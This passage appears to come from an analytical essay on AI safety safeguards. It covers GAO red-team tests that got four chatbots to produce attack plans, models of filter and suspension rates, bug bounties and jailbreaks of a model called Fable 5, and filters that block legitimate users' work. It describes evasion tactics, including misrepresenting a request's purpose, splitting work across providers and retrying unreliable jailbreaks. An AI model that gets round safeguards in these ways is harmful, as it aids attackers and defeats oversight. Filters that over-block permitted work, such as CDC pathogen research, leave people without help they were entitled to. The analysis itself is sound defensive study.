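GAO's investigators triggered safeguards on every platform they tested, got past them and had feasible information for an attack in less than 12 hours. GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

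Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which draws on reporting by the news channel MS NOW, says that one platform locked the investigators' account only after they had the information. Another platform erased parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake.

GAO sent one of the companies more than 300 prompts. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, told FedScoop in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that the company classed about a third of its responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something less harmful. By that count, the safeguards appeared to work on almost every prompt, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

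The breakdown also suggests that refusals rarely led to suspension. If about 100 refusals went to one account that stayed open, b was probably below 3%. If b were 5%, an account would stay open through 100 refusals only 0.6% of the time. But GAO may have used more than one account, and b could then have been higher.

*Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each platform faced one scenario, once, and that Walsh said the tests weren't a statistically significant sample. Four successes out of four are still some evidence. If campaigns like GAO's succeeded less than 47% of the time, the chance of all four succeeding would be less than 5%. This calculation treats the four as independent, although one agency planned them all and chose only two scenarios.

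GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan. It didn't test every step, and it found errors, such as roads in the wrong place on a map.

The companies objected, among other things, that the tests had no control group to show whether a search engine would have produced the same material. GAO agrees that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. A control group would have been a good way to check that estimate. It wouldn't have changed the finding about the safeguards, because they were supposed to stop the assistants from helping with such a plan whether or not the facts were public.

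SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid US account. The company considers such accounts lower risk and moderates them under different rules. In the model's terms, a paid US account may have a lower b, and an attacker can buy one as easily as GAO did.

Google and OpenAI said that GAO had tested older versions, and ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that all four companies have improved their models and safeguards since. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. The tests are therefore strong evidence about the four products in spring 2026 but weaker evidence about them now.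 Repeating the tests covertly on the current versions would show how much has changed.

### Filters and monitoring

A provider can lower p by adding filters. These are separate from the model, so an attacker who overcomes the model's refusals hasn't disabled them, as Anthropic told SecurityWeek, a trade news site. If an attack gets past the model 10% of the time and past the filter 10% of the time, and the two are independent, it gets past both 1% of the time. If the same wording defeats both, the figure could be as high as 10%. Multiplying the two rates is therefore safe only after a test of the whole system has confirmed the result.

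The filters on Fable 5 show how a provider decides where to draw the line. Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, are part of a security professional's job but could do serious harm.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, tend to help defenders.
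- Benign uses include fixing known flaws and managing updates.

Anthropic wants the filters to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. The filters also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones, because Anthropic deliberately set them to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. It calls this extra blocking the "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

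Filters that read one message at a time can miss an attacker who sends many suspicious but ambiguous messages. A provider can catch more such attackers by combining evidence across each user's conversations. Suppose a filter flags 20% of an attacker's conversations and 1% of an ordinary user's, and the provider investigates anyone with at least three flags in 20 conversations. If the flags are independent, this rule catches 79% of attackers and 0.1% of ordinary users. Suspending people at the first flag would affect 18% of ordinary users over the same 20 conversations.

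The rule still allows the attacker up to 20 conversations, so it works best alongside filters that keep p low. An attacker can also divide the work between companies. OpenAI notes in a February 2026 report that malicious users may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Each company then sees only part of the activity, and if one suspends the attacker, the attacker's accounts with the others stay open.

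### How much work a break takes

Safeguards can be useful without being unbreakable, since many attackers will give up if breaking them takes weeks. In the published evidence, the time needed ranges from minutes to more than 1,000 hours, mainly because the evidence covers different kinds of break.

In the 2024 tests by Li and colleagues, people took 13 to 17 minutes on average to successfully attack a small defended model. GAO's investigators took up to 12 hours to get a feasible plan from a complete product. Both groups wanted help with a particular goal. A universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, is much harder to find. SecurityWeek reports that an external bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses, ran for over 1,000 hours on Fable 5's filters without producing one.

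If those were hours of people's work, the rule for clean tests implies that people like these would find at most roughly three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or one in about 330 hours, at 95% confidence. Ten people working full time would put in 330 hours in a little over four days. One jailbreak per 330 hours is the worst case consistent with the data, and finding one could take far longer. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000, which also suggests that the work is beyond a casual attacker.

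But narrower jailbreaks can matter too. Less than two weeks after Fable 5's release, a report from Amazon led the US government to impose export controls on the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. The bounty hadn't ruled this out, because a jailbreak can be useful for one kind of task without being universal.

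Not every reported jailbreak is real. Anthropic examined another researcher's claim and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging its own product, so an outside assessment would carry more weight.

### Repairing a weakness

A repair lowers p for everyone at once, including people with new accounts. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new filter that sends suspicious requests to the older model Claude Opus 4.8. By the company's account, this stops the reported technique in more than 99% of tests, according to Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. (The export controls caused the withdrawal, so this isn't a measure of how long the repair took.)

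A technique that gets through 1% of the time is still a risk if an attacker can repeat it, so the new filter works much better if blocked attempts also count towards suspension. The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, and an attacker who knows about the filter will look for a variation.

A provider can invite researchers to report weaknesses so that it can repair them. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 that involve computer attacks. It has also drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of these jailbreaks, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and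 how easily attackers can find out about it.

A jailbreak's score can change over time if it is measured against existing tools. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe because no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak would get a 0.

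The draft has no separate score for how often a jailbreak works. Unreliable output can lower the score, because an attacker then needs the expertise to tell good answers from bad ones. But if success is easy to recognise, the attacker can keep retrying, and a technique that works 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. Anthropic can raise the final level when the output is severe enough, even if the technique is unreliable. It would be simpler to require the per-attempt success rate in every report. The developer could also use that rate to work out how many times to retry an attack before closing the case.

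### The cost to legitimate users

Stricter filters also stop people who mean no harm. According to SecurityWeek, early data showed that up to 5% of Fable 5 sessions had at least one request sent to the weaker model.

Some of those sessions did involve requests that Anthropic wanted to stop, so this figure isn't a false positive rate. But attackers are probably rare. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and the filters caught every one, 49 of every 50 affected sessions would still be harmless. Even if one in 100 were harmful, four of every five affected sessions would be harmless.

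The burden falls mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles an attack. Anthropic expected its biology filters to flag many legitimate users' questions and send them to a less capable model. It accepted this because it judged that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. An average over all users hides such cases. If biologists account for 1% of sessions and the filters interrupt half of those, the overall interruption rate rises by only half a percentage point.

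Providers can reduce the damage by telling users when a safeguard has acted, but attackers can learn from the same message. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. After complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that hiding them had been the wrong trade-off and that it would make them visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its filters against new threats. Hidden safeguards also make testing harder, because an outside tester can't easily tell whether a poor answer comes from the model's limits or from a filter.

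False positives make suspension riskier as well. With a b of 5%, a security professional who triggers ten false alarms has a 40% chance of losing the account. Raising b to 20% to stop attackers would raise that chance to 89%. Requiring several flags protects people who trigger one by accident, but not those who trigger them every day at work. The provider needs a way to verify who these professionals are and give them wider access, and a person needs to review any suspension of their accounts. Anthropic plans to keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it has better controls of this kind.
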